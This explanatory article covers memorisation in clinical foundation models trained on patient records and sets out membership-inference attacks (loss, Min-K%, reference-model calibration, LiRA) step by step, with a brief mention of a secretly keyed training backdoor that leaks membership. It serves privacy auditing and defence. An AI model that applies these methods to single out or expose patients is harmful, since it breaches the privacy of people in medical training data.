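# Recovering patient records from clinical foundation models: memorisation, membership inference and defences

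## Models trained on patient event sequences and what they might reveal

A clinical foundation model is a machine-learning model that developers train once on the records of many patients, sometimes millions, and then use for many tasks. For example, it might estimate a new patient's risk of dying in hospital and the likely length of their stay. Developers often train it to predict the next entry in a patient event sequence, which is one person's diagnoses, drugs, tests, procedures and the time gaps between them, written in order as codes called tokens.

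Hospitals guard patient records closely, but a trained model is easier to share. It is a file that another hospital can run on its own patients, and some developers publish theirs. Someone who holds or queries the model might be able to learn that a given person was in the training data, infer one of their diagnoses, or reconstruct their record. Renc's doctoral thesis, *Foundation Model for Electronic Health Records* (2025), reports that Microsoft Research and the hospital-software company Epic Systems have already extended one such design, called ETHOS, to hundreds of millions of patients.

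### From hospital record to tokens

For ETHOS, described in *Zero Shot Health Trajectory Prediction Using Transformer*, Renc, Jia and colleagues (2024) converted patient records into sequences of tokens. They took twelve tables from a hospital database, sorted each patient's events by the patient's age at the time, and rewrote every event as one to seven tokens.

ETHOS splits each drug code into several tokens. Metformin, a common diabetes drug, has the code A10BA02 in the international drug classification, which ETHOS writes as A10, B and A02. A10 stands for drugs used in diabetes, B for glucose-lowering drugs other than insulin, and A02 for the chemical group and the substance. Two diabetes drugs share their first token, so what a model learns about one helps it with the other. ETHOS splits diagnosis codes in a similar way, so that E11.65, type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar, becomes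 E11 and 65, and a longer code takes a third token. Each of the seven characters in a procedure code gets its own token.

Measurements lose most of their detail. ETHOS keeps the 200 most frequent laboratory tests and writes each result as the test's name followed by its decile, one of ten equal-sized groups of results in the training data. A glucose reading in the top tenth becomes "glucose, decile 10", whatever the exact figure.

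ETHOS uses thirteen tokens to represent the time between events. Gaps under five minutes get no token, and gaps of more than a year become several six-month tokens in a row, so 1.4 years becomes three tokens. ETHOS then drops the original timestamps. Every sequence starts with six fixed tokens for the patient's sex, race, marital status, body mass index, age and record start date, with the last two given in five-year bands.

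An invented patient, slightly simplified, comes out like this:

| What happened | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Fixed facts about her | female · white · married · body mass index decile 8 · age 65–70 · start-date band |
| She arrives at the emergency department | emergency arrival |
| Three hours pass | 2–6 hours |
| Her blood glucose is very high | glucose · decile 10 |
| Eight hours pass | 6–12 hours |
| The hospital admits her for observation | inpatient admission · observation · Medicare |
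| Diagnosis: type 2 diabetes with high blood sugar | E11 · 65 |
| Ninety minutes pass | 1–2 hours |
| A nurse gives her metformin | A10 · B · A02 |
| Seven hours pass | 6–12 hours |
| She goes home after a short stay | discharge · decile 2 · home · billing group |
| Nearly a year and a half passes | 6 months · 6 months · 6 months |
| She comes back to the emergency department | emergency arrival |

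The string is 29 tokens long. It preserves every diagnosis, the order of events and their rough spacing, but nobody could use it to work out her exact glucose reading or the hour she arrived.

Other designs keep less detail about each patient. Delphi, the model in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, represents a patient's history mainly as top-level diagnosis codes, each with the age at first diagnosis, and has a vocabulary of 1,258 tokens. This limits what can leak, because a model cannot reproduce a prescription for which it has no token.

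### Predicting the next event

During training, the model takes in the tokens so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that step is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the average loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

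where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppose the model gives A10 a probability of 0.5 just before the nurse hands over the metformin. The loss at that step is 0.69. Had the probability been 0.05, the loss would be 3.0. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 4,500 tokens would score 8.4 at every step. Training changes the parameters little by little so that the average falls.

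Many attacks look for unusually low loss on a patient's record, but loss alone does not distinguish memorisation from ordinary predictability. Memorisation is the part of a model's behaviour on a record that exists only because that record was in the training data. Loss can also be low because the record contains events that are easy to predict for any patient, such as a metformin prescription after a high glucose reading.

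A program generates a continuation by drawing one token according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the string and repeating. Ordinary clinical use relies on the same procedure, so an attacker who draws continuations is using the model as its makers intended. In *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, for example, Renc, Grzeszczyk and colleagues (2025) generated at least 100 possible futures for each prediction and used the share containing an event, such as a move to intensive care, as the patient's risk of that event.

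An encoder model instead turns a stretch of a patient's record into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises it. A hospital can then train a small classifier on those numbers. BEHRT and Med-BERT, two of the early record models that Renc traces, are encoders. Encoders do not ordinarily write out events, so anyone looking for a diagnosis in an embedding has to train a second model to find it.

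### MIMIC-IV and the two audited models

An auditor has to know exactly who was in the training data, which rules out most models that companies and hospitals have trained on private records. Auditors therefore usually work with models trained on MIMIC-IV. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a database from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, covering adults who came to its emergency department or an intensive care unit between 2008 and 2019. Researchers can obtain the data after completing a training course and signing a data use agreement. ETHOS was trained on version 2.2, which covers 299,712 patients. The latest version extends the data to 2022 and covers 364,627 patients, according to Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) in *MIMIC-IV*, the dataset's official page. They also ask researchers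 to treat any model derived from the data as sensitive and to share it only under the terms that govern the data.

Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, audited EHRMamba2, a version of the design introduced in *EHRMamba* (Fallahpour, Alinoori and colleagues, 2024). They chose it partly because it both generates records and produces embeddings, so they could run both kinds of test on one model. Its architecture is also public, so others can retrain it, and its training data come from MIMIC-IV. Its only demographic input is age, and it records only time gaps longer than an hour.

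The audit assumes an attacker who can send prompts to the model and read its outputs. Tonekaboni and colleagues varied what the attacker knows in advance, from nothing, to the patient's age, to the first 10, 20 or 50 codes of the record. They also marked certain infectious disease, substance abuse and mental health diagnoses as sensitive, so that leaking an HIV diagnosis would be treated as more serious than leaking a blood count.

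In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained their own model on version 2.2, using the ETHOS scheme. The model uses the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model and has 49.5 million parameters, a vocabulary of 4,509 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens. The training set contains 228,508 patients and about 290 million tokens. Another 57,098 patients from the same hospital were held out as a comparison group. If the model does something equally well for both groups, training on a patient's records does not explain it.

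The median patient in this training set has 337 tokens, and the longest record has 221,352. Stibbe and colleagues' quartiles for record length imply that the quarter of patients with the longest records supply at least 70% of all tokens, so the model learns mostly from people who were in hospital a great deal.

They examined the model early in training (30,000 steps), at its lowest loss on held-out patients (550,000) and at the end of the run (about 730,000). If every step used 128 full windows, as the stated batch size suggests, the full run made more than 600 passes over the data. This much repetition makes the model a fairly demanding test case for memorisation despite its modest size.

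Both models were trained on data from a single Boston hospital. Findings about them could overstate or understate memorisation in a model trained on hundreds of millions of patients. Each patient would be a smaller part of the data, but the model may also have far more capacity to memorise individual records.

### What an attacker may want

Take the invented patient again, and suppose that a former employer knows her age and remembers when she was off sick.

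The employer might want to know only whether her record was in the training data. Deciding that from the model's behaviour is membership inference.

Or the employer might want one fact, such as whether she has ever had a diagnosis of alcohol dependence. Learning it counts as attribute disclosure only if the model retained the fact from her own record. Tonekaboni and colleagues illustrate this condition with tuberculosis. A good model should suggest the disease for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain merely because that same patient had tuberculosis in the training data. A correct guess based on telling symptoms is not disclosure, because the model would make the same guess about a patient whose record it was never trained on.

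The most ambitious goal is extraction, which means getting the model to produce events from her record that the employer did not supply. Tonekaboni and colleagues count an extraction as successful only if the prompt, joined with the model's most probable continuation, forms part of a real training record.

Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) point out that a generated record can look plausible without belonging to anyone in the training data. An attacker trying to extract records without a copy of that data therefore needs some way to tell real records from invented ones, and a membership inference test is one of the few available. Their paper, *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, also argues for judging a leak by what the attacker had to know beforehand as well as by what the model revealed. It is alarming if a model reveals a diagnosis when given only a patient's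 age. It is much less alarming if the attacker first had to enter fifty correct codes from the patient's record, since anyone who has those codes already knows a good deal about the patient.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker's options depend on how the owner releases the model. If a web page returns generated continuations, the attacker can roughly estimate an event's probability by counting how often it appears in them. But an event that the model produces once in a thousand continuations will usually not appear in a hundred.

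Some programming interfaces also return the model's probabilities, so an attacker can feed in a suspected record and compute its loss exactly, without sampling. The term "black box" can mislead because it often covers both these interfaces and those that return only finished continuations. The audit of EHRMamba2 describes its tests as black-box, but its membership test uses the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. An interface that returns only finished continuations would not provide those scores.

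If an interface returns embeddings, an attacker can also collect them for patients whose diagnoses are already known, train a classifier to predict diagnoses from them, and apply it to the target's embedding.

An attacker who has the weights, the file of model parameters, gets all of this at once. They can also inspect the model's internal workings, train it further and run as many queries as their hardware allows, without the owner seeing any of it. In 2024, Renc and colleagues announced the weights of ETHOS as a public download, so this kind of access is a practical concern.

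### How to score an attack

A membership attack gives each record a score and flags those above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of members it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members it flags. The counts below are invented examples for one attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 held-out patients at two thresholds.

| | Members flagged | Held-out patients flagged | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
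|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose threshold | 550 | 450 | 55% | 45% |
| Strict threshold | 20 | 1 | 2% | 0.1% |

AUROC summarises an attack's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the attack scores a random member of the training set above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The attack in the table has an AUROC of about 0.55 and is nearly useless against most patients, but at the strict threshold, 20 of the 21 people it flags were in the training data. A low AUROC therefore doesn't rule out serious exposure for a few patients.

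This precision also depends on the share of members among the people tested. The table has equal numbers of members and non-members. In a city where one resident in a hundred was in the training data, the strict threshold would flag 99 non-members for every 20 members, so any one person flagged would probably not be a member. An attack on the general public therefore needs a very low false-positive rate to be informative. A positive result is more reliable when the attacker already suspects that a particular person was a patient at the hospital.

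### Why de-identification does not settle the matter

All of this concerns de-identified data. Johnson and colleagues removed names and the other kinds of identifier among the 18 listed in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and shifted each patient's dates by a random offset. According to the official page, everyone over 89 is placed in a single age group. But each patient's dates all shift by the same amount, so two events four hours apart in the hospital are still four hours apart in the dataset. Researchers need those intervals, but the intervals also help to make a sequence recognisable to someone who knows when a person was ill.

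A short stretch of a patient's record can be enough to single it out. In one test, Stibbe and colleagues gave the model the shortest opening stretch of each chosen training patient's record that no other training patient shared. These stretches contained little clinical information, yet each was unique among 228,508 people, even after ETHOS had grouped measurements into deciles and times into bands. Some patients are even easier to identify. Tonekaboni and colleagues found diagnoses and procedures that occur only once in the training data, and they flag patients over 85, about 5% of MIMIC-IV, as easier to identify than most.

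Even if the invented patient's record is unique, the employer could put a name to it only by knowing some of her events from elsewhere, perhaps from a sick note or something she posted online. Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV can search the records directly, so a model trained on it gives them no new information. The risk is greater when a hospital keeps its records private but releases a model trained on them. Tonekaboni and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that even then, an ordinary data breach is often a simpler way to get the same information.

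Revealing membership can do harm by itself, and how much depends on who was in the training data. Membership in MIMIC-IV reveals that a person visited the emergency department or intensive care unit of one Boston hospital within a span of years. Most people would not mind that much, though it tells a stranger where they received care. Accordingly, Tonekaboni and colleagues held in their 2025 audit that detecting membership is not a privacy risk by itself, especially with de-identified data. The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with the audit, adds the case of a cohort whose patients all have a particular condition. If a clinic trains a model only on its HIV patients, a successful membership test reveals the diagnosis without the attacker having to extract any events.

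## How training stores information about one patient

When training reaches the invented patient's record, it adjusts the model's parameters so that her events become slightly more probable. Training on thousands of other records adjusts the same parameters, so nobody can identify which ones store her diabetes. To find out what the model kept from her record, an auditor has to compare the model with others that never trained on it. Most precise measurements start from this comparison, which Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, call the established gold standard. Tonekaboni and colleagues, however, regard even the definition of memorisation in health-record models as an open problem.

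### Training with and without the record

Let $A$ be a training procedure that turns a dataset $S$ into a model $A(S)$, and let $M(f,x)$ measure how well a model $f$ predicts a record $x$. The memorisation of $x$ is

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\big[M(A(S),x)\big].$$

The left-hand average is over models trained with $x$, and the right-hand average is over models trained without it. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) introduced this kind of score for classifiers, which output a single label. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) adapted it to sequences by letting $M$ be the share of tokens for which the model's top guess is correct.

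Suppose models trained with the invented patient's record correctly predict 62% of its tokens on average, and models trained without it correctly predict 55%. The 55% is how predictable the record is to models that never saw it, so her memorisation score is the difference, 0.07.

Both terms are averages because training is partly random. Two runs on identical data start from different parameters and end with slightly different models, and that noise can swamp the effect of one record. Retraining many times without each record in turn would take millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a cheaper method:

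1. Draw many random subsets of the data and train one model on each.
2. For a given record, sort the models by whether their subset contained it.
3. Average the performance on that record within each group and subtract.

The same models can be used for every record, so the number of training runs no longer grows with the dataset. Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 models on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and 4,000 on each of two smaller image sets, with each model trained on 70% of the data. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models per text collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. They found that 96 models were nearly enough to rank documents reliably.

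Knolle and colleagues trained 200 models on random halves of the *patients*, so each person's training records were either all included or all left out. This matters for hospital data because if an auditor removes only one of a patient's ten admissions, the model may predict it almost as well as before. The score will then be low even though the model has learned a great deal about that patient.

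The method has two drawbacks. It describes models trained on a fraction of the data, in which each patient has somewhat more influence than in the full model. It also requires retraining, which someone with only the published model cannot do. Comparing training patients with held-out patients, as Stibbe and colleagues mostly did, requires only one model but does not give a score for individual patients.

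### What an attacker gains from the average gap

A model overfits when it performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that overfitting always lets an attacker infer, better than chance, whether a record was in the training data.

In their set-up, the attacker receives either a random training record or a fresh record from the same population, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The attacker's *advantage* is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

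Suppose the model's loss $\ell$ on a record is never negative and never exceeds some number $B$. The attacker computes the loss, answers "not a member" with probability $\ell/B$, and otherwise answers "member". On training records the attacker therefore answers "member" with average probability $1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]/B$, which is the true-positive rate. On new records the average probability is $1-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]/B$, the false-positive rate. Subtracting one from the other gives

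$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[\ell]}{B}.$$

The numerator is the generalisation gap, the usual measure of overfitting. If the loss is the share of tokens the model guesses wrongly, then $B=1$ and the advantage equals the gap. For example, if a model gets 40% of tokens wrong on training patients and 42% wrong on held-out patients, this attacker's advantage is 0.02. The attacker would first have to cap the logarithmic loss used in training, which has no upper bound because a model can give the true token a probability arbitrarily close to zero.

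Other attacks can do better than this simple one, so the formula gives a lower bound on what a model leaks. Yeom and colleagues also showed that a model can leak membership with almost no overfitting. In their construction, a dishonest developer uses a secret key to turn each training record into a few meaningless inputs with arbitrary answers, and trains the model on those as well. Anyone with the key can identify members almost perfectly by checking whether the model returns those answers. On ordinary inputs, the model behaves much as it would have without the extra training. Honest developers don't do this, but the example rules out any general proof that a model with little overfitting doesn't leak membership.

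A model that nobody has tampered with can also have a small generalisation gap and still memorise some patients strongly. Feldman proved that the expected gap equals the average memorisation score over the training set, apart from a negligible correction for training on one record fewer. Suppose the gap is half a percentage point in a model trained on 228,508 people. Every patient might have a score of 0.005, which would expose each of them very little. Alternatively, 2,285 patients (1% of the total) might have scores of 0.5 while everyone else has zero. The gap and Yeom's advantage would be the same in both cases.

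Real scores vary widely between training examples. In one set of news articles, Zhang and colleagues' models guessed 47.6% of tokens correctly in the training texts and 31.1% in new ones, so the average score should be about 0.165. The examples they print range from about 0.04 for boilerplate notices about stock options to 0.65 for an old press release in capital letters. Knolle and colleagues found similar variation in models that make diagnoses from heart traces, chest X-rays and emergency-department records. Including a patient's earlier records in training changed the model's predictions for that patient's later records only slightly on average, but for some records it moved the predicted probability of a condition by more than 70 percentage points. When they split the models at random, rather than by whether training had included the earlier records, no record showed a significant difference.

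### Why accuracy may require memorising rare cases

Feldman argued that trying to remove the problem by preventing the model from fitting unusual patients can make it less accurate, and that this loss is unavoidable for some kinds of data.

Suppose a hospital's training data covers 228,508 patients, and only one has acute porphyria, a rare metabolic disease that can cause abdominal pain, dark urine and low blood sodium. No other record links those signs to that diagnosis, so the model can learn to recognise the next case only from this patient's record. Learning the link this way is memorisation under the definition above, because a model trained without the record would miss the next case.

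The value of memorising the link depends on how common such patients are. If one person in 200,000 has the disease, the next 228,508 patients will probably include another case, and the memorised link will help. If the odd combination came from a coding error, or occurs once in 50 million people, the link will almost certainly never help anyone. The training procedure cannot distinguish useful cases from useless ones with a single example of each, so it has to memorise both to get the benefit of the useful ones.

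One rare disease hardly affects overall accuracy, but there may be thousands of rare kinds of patient. Feldman calculated an example with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are the only ones of their kind. A procedure that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable error rate, which is about 15% if there are ten possible labels.

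The argument assumes that kinds of patient with a frequency of around one in $n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, together make up a sizeable share of the population. If every kind is either common or vanishingly rare, a model loses almost no accuracy by ignoring examples that are the only one of their kind. The kinds must also be distinct enough that the right label cannot be inferred from patients of other kinds, and fitting one example must improve predictions for the rest of its kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey of this theory, concludes that it is unclear how far such results apply to typical datasets.

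Hospital data probably meet the first condition, since medicine has many rare diseases. The second is less certain for models like ETHOS, because a rare diagnosis can share tokens with more common, related diagnoses. The theorem also covers only the label, not the rest of the record. To recognise the next porphyria patient, a model needs the link between signs and diagnosis, but not the date bands, insurance type or unrelated knee operation from the first patient's record. Feldman's argument gives reason to expect some memorisation in any accurate clinical model, but it doesn't show that accuracy requires storing whole histories.

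Experiments on photographs support the idea, though the effect is modest. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images. They also found 1,298 test images, out of 50,000, for which a single memorised training image made a large difference. In most of these pairs, the two images looked alike, much as two patients with the same rare disease might have similar records. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the argument to new combinations of rare features that the model has memorised separately.

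Limiting memorisation raises error rates more for some groups than for others. In another of Feldman's calculations, two groups have equally varied patients, but one supplies 50,000 training examples and the other 10,000. Halving the procedure's ability to memorise raises the error rate by about 1.5 percentage points in the larger group and 3.5 in the smaller one. Patients from a small minority may therefore be harmed most when a model is prevented from memorising, as well as when it memorises them.

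### How much could fit in the parameters

Memorisation can also be measured in bits. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) compares the trained model with a reference model that captures only general patterns. If the reference model gives the next token a probability of 1/64, a compression program using it needs 6 bits to encode the token. If the trained model gives the token a probability of 1/8, the program needs only 3 bits, and the 3 bits saved count as memorisation.

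Morris and colleagues measured the most a model can memorise by training on data with no general patterns. Each sequence was 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits that no other sequence could help to predict. They trained GPT-2-type models with roughly 100,000 to 20 million parameters for a million steps on increasingly large datasets. The models memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain dataset size, the total number of memorised bits levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter for models using 16-bit numbers. Switching to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

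Stibbe and colleagues' clinical model is of the same type. With its vocabulary of 4,509 tokens, one token can carry at most $\log_2 4509 \approx 12.1$ bits, and its 49.5 million parameters give these figures:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Capacity of the whole model at 3.6 bits per parameter | 178 million |
| Equal share for each of 228,508 patients | 780 |
| Equal share if the training data held only 1,000 patients | 178,000 |
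| Most that a record of mean length (1,269 tokens) can contain | 15,400 |
| Most that a record of median length (337 tokens) can contain | 4,100 |

An equal share of 780 bits would cover about 64 tokens of arbitrary content, or 5% of a record of mean length. With 1,000 patients, each share is more than eleven times what such a record can contain. When Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model to 1,000 patients, it did memorise nearly all the planted labels.

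The 780 bits are an upper limit on the average, and actual storage could be far lower. A model trained on random tokens can only memorise them, whereas a clinical model uses much of its capacity for patterns that many patients share. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment on web text, memorisation fell once the dataset exceeded the model's capacity, and predictions on new text improved.

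Even so, the average does not limit what the model stores about any one patient, because nothing forces the model to divide its capacity equally. The 178 million bits could hold about 11,600 records of mean length in full if the model stored nothing else. The figure of 15,400 bits per record also overstates what there is to memorise, since much of a record is predictable. If a good model that never trained on the record needed 2 bits per token to encode it, only about 2,500 bits would be left to memorise, and 780 bits would cover nearly a third of them. A single sensitive fact takes far less space, since recording whether someone has ever had an HIV diagnosis needs at most one bit.

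Stored bits may also help little with extraction. If the 780 bits were spread evenly over 1,269 tokens, they would multiply each token's probability by about 1.5, for example from 10% to 15%. An attacker who already had the whole record could add up those small differences and might well recognise it as training data, but an attacker who had only the opening would rarely get the model to write out the rest.

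The figure of 3.6 bits depends on how it is measured. Morris and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on what a model could hold, since training may not find the best way to store the data. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed their approach with random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter for its own transformers, which would reduce the equal share to 170 bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on invented biographies that found 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit with 100 repetitions. Stibbe and colleagues' full run made about 600 passes, so by that measure an equal share would be between 220 and 430 bits.

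Basareh and colleagues themselves argue that figures of this kind underestimate how much larger models can memorise. They trained small transformers on random facts, repeating each up to 40,000 times, and looked for the narrowest model that could memorise them all. The required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the vocabulary and the table of numbers that represents it also grew with the number of facts. A clinical model's vocabulary stays at a few thousand codes however many patients it trains on, so the result may not apply to clinical models.

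The one firm limit on how much the model can store is the size of its file. At 32 bits per parameter, its 49.5 million parameters take up 1.6 billion bits, or about 6,900 bits per patient.

### What raises or lowers storage

Model size and the number of patients have opposite effects on how much a model memorises about each patient. On web text, Morris and colleagues found that memorisation of each text rose with the number of parameters and fell with the size of the dataset. They tested a model of 1.56 billion parameters with a simple membership attack, for which a score of 0.5 was equivalent to guessing. The attack scored 0.96 when the training data held 19 million short texts (0.8 tokens per parameter) and 0.55 when they held 171 million (7 tokens per parameter). Stibbe and colleagues' model has about 5.9 tokens per parameter, which on web text would put the attack only moderately above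 guessing. The comparison is rough, because those texts were 64 tokens long and a patient's record usually gives an attacker much more evidence to combine.

When developers enlarge a model and its dataset together, the effect on membership inference is hard to predict. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained each model for one pass over a dataset with 20 tokens per parameter. Their attack had an AUROC of 0.699 against a model with 85 million parameters, 0.547 at 489 million, 0.654 at 604 million and 0.553 at about a billion. They had expected the AUROC to stay roughly constant and could not fully explain the variation.

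*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) tested dilution by planting the same texts in training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The models memorised the texts less well in the larger set. This suggests that a model trained on hundreds of millions of patients will retain less about each of them than one trained on a single hospital's patients, provided the model does not grow as fast as the data. However, a larger database also adds new one-of-a-kind patients, and Feldman's argument still applies to them.

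**Passes over the data.** Hayes and colleagues trained a 44-million-parameter model once through a full dataset, and the same design twice through half of it. The amount of training was the same, but AUROC was 0.620 with one pass and 0.744 with two. Part of that difference may come from the smaller dataset. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same articles through 60 passes. Scores rose consistently for about 59% of the articles, and none fell by a meaningful amount. *EL-MIA* (2025) tested whether attackers could detect sensitive details, such as names, in training text, and found that the risk rose with each pass at every model size.

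Wei and colleagues planted texts at different stages of training and found that the model could forget those it saw early and never saw again. They recommend training on sensitive data first. This helps only when training goes through the data once or a few times, because in a run with hundreds of passes the model keeps seeing every patient's record until the end.

A model is more likely to reproduce a text word for word if the text is repeated in its training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls this the most widely corroborated finding in the field and adds that larger models need fewer repetitions. The effect can be abrupt. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) describes an image generator trained on 50,000 small pictures, a few of them duplicated. On the paper's measure of memorisation, pictures that appeared once had a median of 0.142, almost the same as the 0.137 for pictures outside the training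 data. Pictures with eight or more copies scored between 1.04 and 1.43, and a third of the generator's output consisted of copies of repeated pictures.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that among news articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower counterfactual scores (a correlation of −0.39). Removing one copy changes little if the model can learn the same words from the others.

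Repeated entries in hospital records pose a greater privacy risk when they all come from one patient. A model that reproduces the set of routine blood tests that a thousand patients receive after surgery reveals nothing about any of them. But if one patient's unusual drug combination appears at each of her twenty admissions, the model may learn it thoroughly from her records alone. Only an audit that removes all her admissions at once would detect this.

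**Rarity.** Hartley, Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks memorise personal information from one sample*, gave a single training example a feature that appeared nowhere else. In a simple artificial dataset, 82.6% of their networks memorised the feature when every other example had a zero in its place, compared with 41.4% when the other examples had varied values there. The networks memorised it even though the researchers stopped training when performance on separate data peaked, the usual precaution against overfitting. A code that only one patient in the database has resembles the first case, while an unusual blood pressure is closer to the second because other patients' blood pressures also vary.

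But the strangest records are not always the most memorised. Zhang and colleagues found the highest memorisation scores among texts of middling difficulty. The models did poorly on the hardest texts, such as badly garbled ones, even after training on them, so the training made little measurable difference.

**Type of model.** Knolle and colleagues trained three kinds of model on the same emergency-department data, tuning each for the best performance on new patients. In a random forest, which combines many decision trees, including a patient's records detectably changed the predictions for 93.5% of training records. The figure was 3.6% for a neural network and 0.8% for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Many of these changes may be too small to expose anyone, and none of the three models predicts sequences of events.

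## Testing whether a patient was in the training data

Suppose the former employer has obtained the invented patient's record and wants to know whether a hospital used it to train a model. A second paper by Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (2026), explains that a membership attack is a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the record was in the training data and that it was not. The attacker computes a score from the model's output on the record, and sets a threshold by also scoring people who were certainly not in the training data. If 1% of them score above 3.2, a threshold of 3.2 gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

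The attacks below differ mainly in the score they use. They all need the suspected record, or a large part of it, and an interface that returns the model's probabilities. Attackers who see only generated records need other methods.

### Loss and the least likely tokens

The simplest score is the negative of the model's average loss on the record, so a lower loss gives a higher score. Computing it requires one query and no other model. But some records are much more predictable than others, and this variation usually affects the loss far more than training on any one record does.

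Min-K% looks only at the tokens that surprised the model most. The attacker sorts the record's tokens by the probability the model gave them, keeps the lowest K%, and averages their log-probabilities:

$$\text{Min-K}(x)=\frac{1}{|S_K|}\sum_{t\in S_K}\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $S_K$ is the set of tokens kept. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar record is more likely to contain a few events the model finds very improbable, whereas training raises the probability of even the odd events in a member's record. For a patient, those events might be a rare diagnosis or an unexpected drug. The attacker needs nothing beyond what the loss attack needs.

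A variant called Min-K%++ first standardises each token's log-probability by subtracting the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary at that position and dividing by the standard deviation. It does this because a probability of 0.05 is low where the model gives one other token most of the probability, but ordinary where the model spreads the probability over hundreds of tokens.

When a model gives a rare diagnosis a low probability, neither version of Min-K% can show whether the cause is the rarity of the diagnosis or the patient's absence from the training data. The example below uses invented probabilities for five tokens from each of two patients. The reference model is a similar model trained on neither patient.

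| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member, target model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Member, reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.30 |
| Non-member, target model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Non-member, reference model | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The member has a complicated history and the non-member a routine one. Their scores are:

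| Score (higher suggests membership) | Member | Non-member |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability (loss attack) | −1.81 | −0.88 |
| Min-K%, keeping the lowest two tokens | −3.11 | −1.26 |
| Average log-probability, target minus reference | +0.42 | 0.00 |

The loss attack and Min-K% both rank the wrong patient higher. Only the comparison with the reference model gets the order right.

### Calibrating against other models

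The reference model's loss measures how hard the record is to predict for a model that never trained on it. If both models assign it a high probability, the record is easy to predict. If only the target model does, memorisation is the more plausible explanation (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, 2026).

A single reference model gives one estimate of the record's difficulty, with no indication of how much that estimate would vary between training runs. The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, measures this variation:

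1. Train many reference models on random subsets of similar patients, so that about half the models train on the target patient's record.
2. Compute the record's loss under each model.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the losses from models that trained on the record and another to the losses from models that did not.
4. Compute the target model's loss on the record, and divide its probability density under the "in" distribution by its density under the "out" distribution.

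$$\Lambda_{\text{LiRA}}(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(\ell_\theta(x))}{p_{\text{out}}(\ell_\theta(x))}$$

Suppose the invented patient's record has an average loss of 2.30 under models that trained on it and 2.45 under models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. If the target model's loss on her record is 2.33, the ratio is about 15, meaning this loss is about 15 times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The same loss would be unremarkable for many other patients, so it is evidence only because the attacker knows what losses to expect for her record.

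An attacker who cannot train models on the target's record can use the "offline" version, which uses only the "out" distribution and measures how unusual the target model's loss would be for a non-member. In the example, the loss is 2.4 standard deviations below the "out" average. A non-member's loss would be that low about 0.8% of the time.

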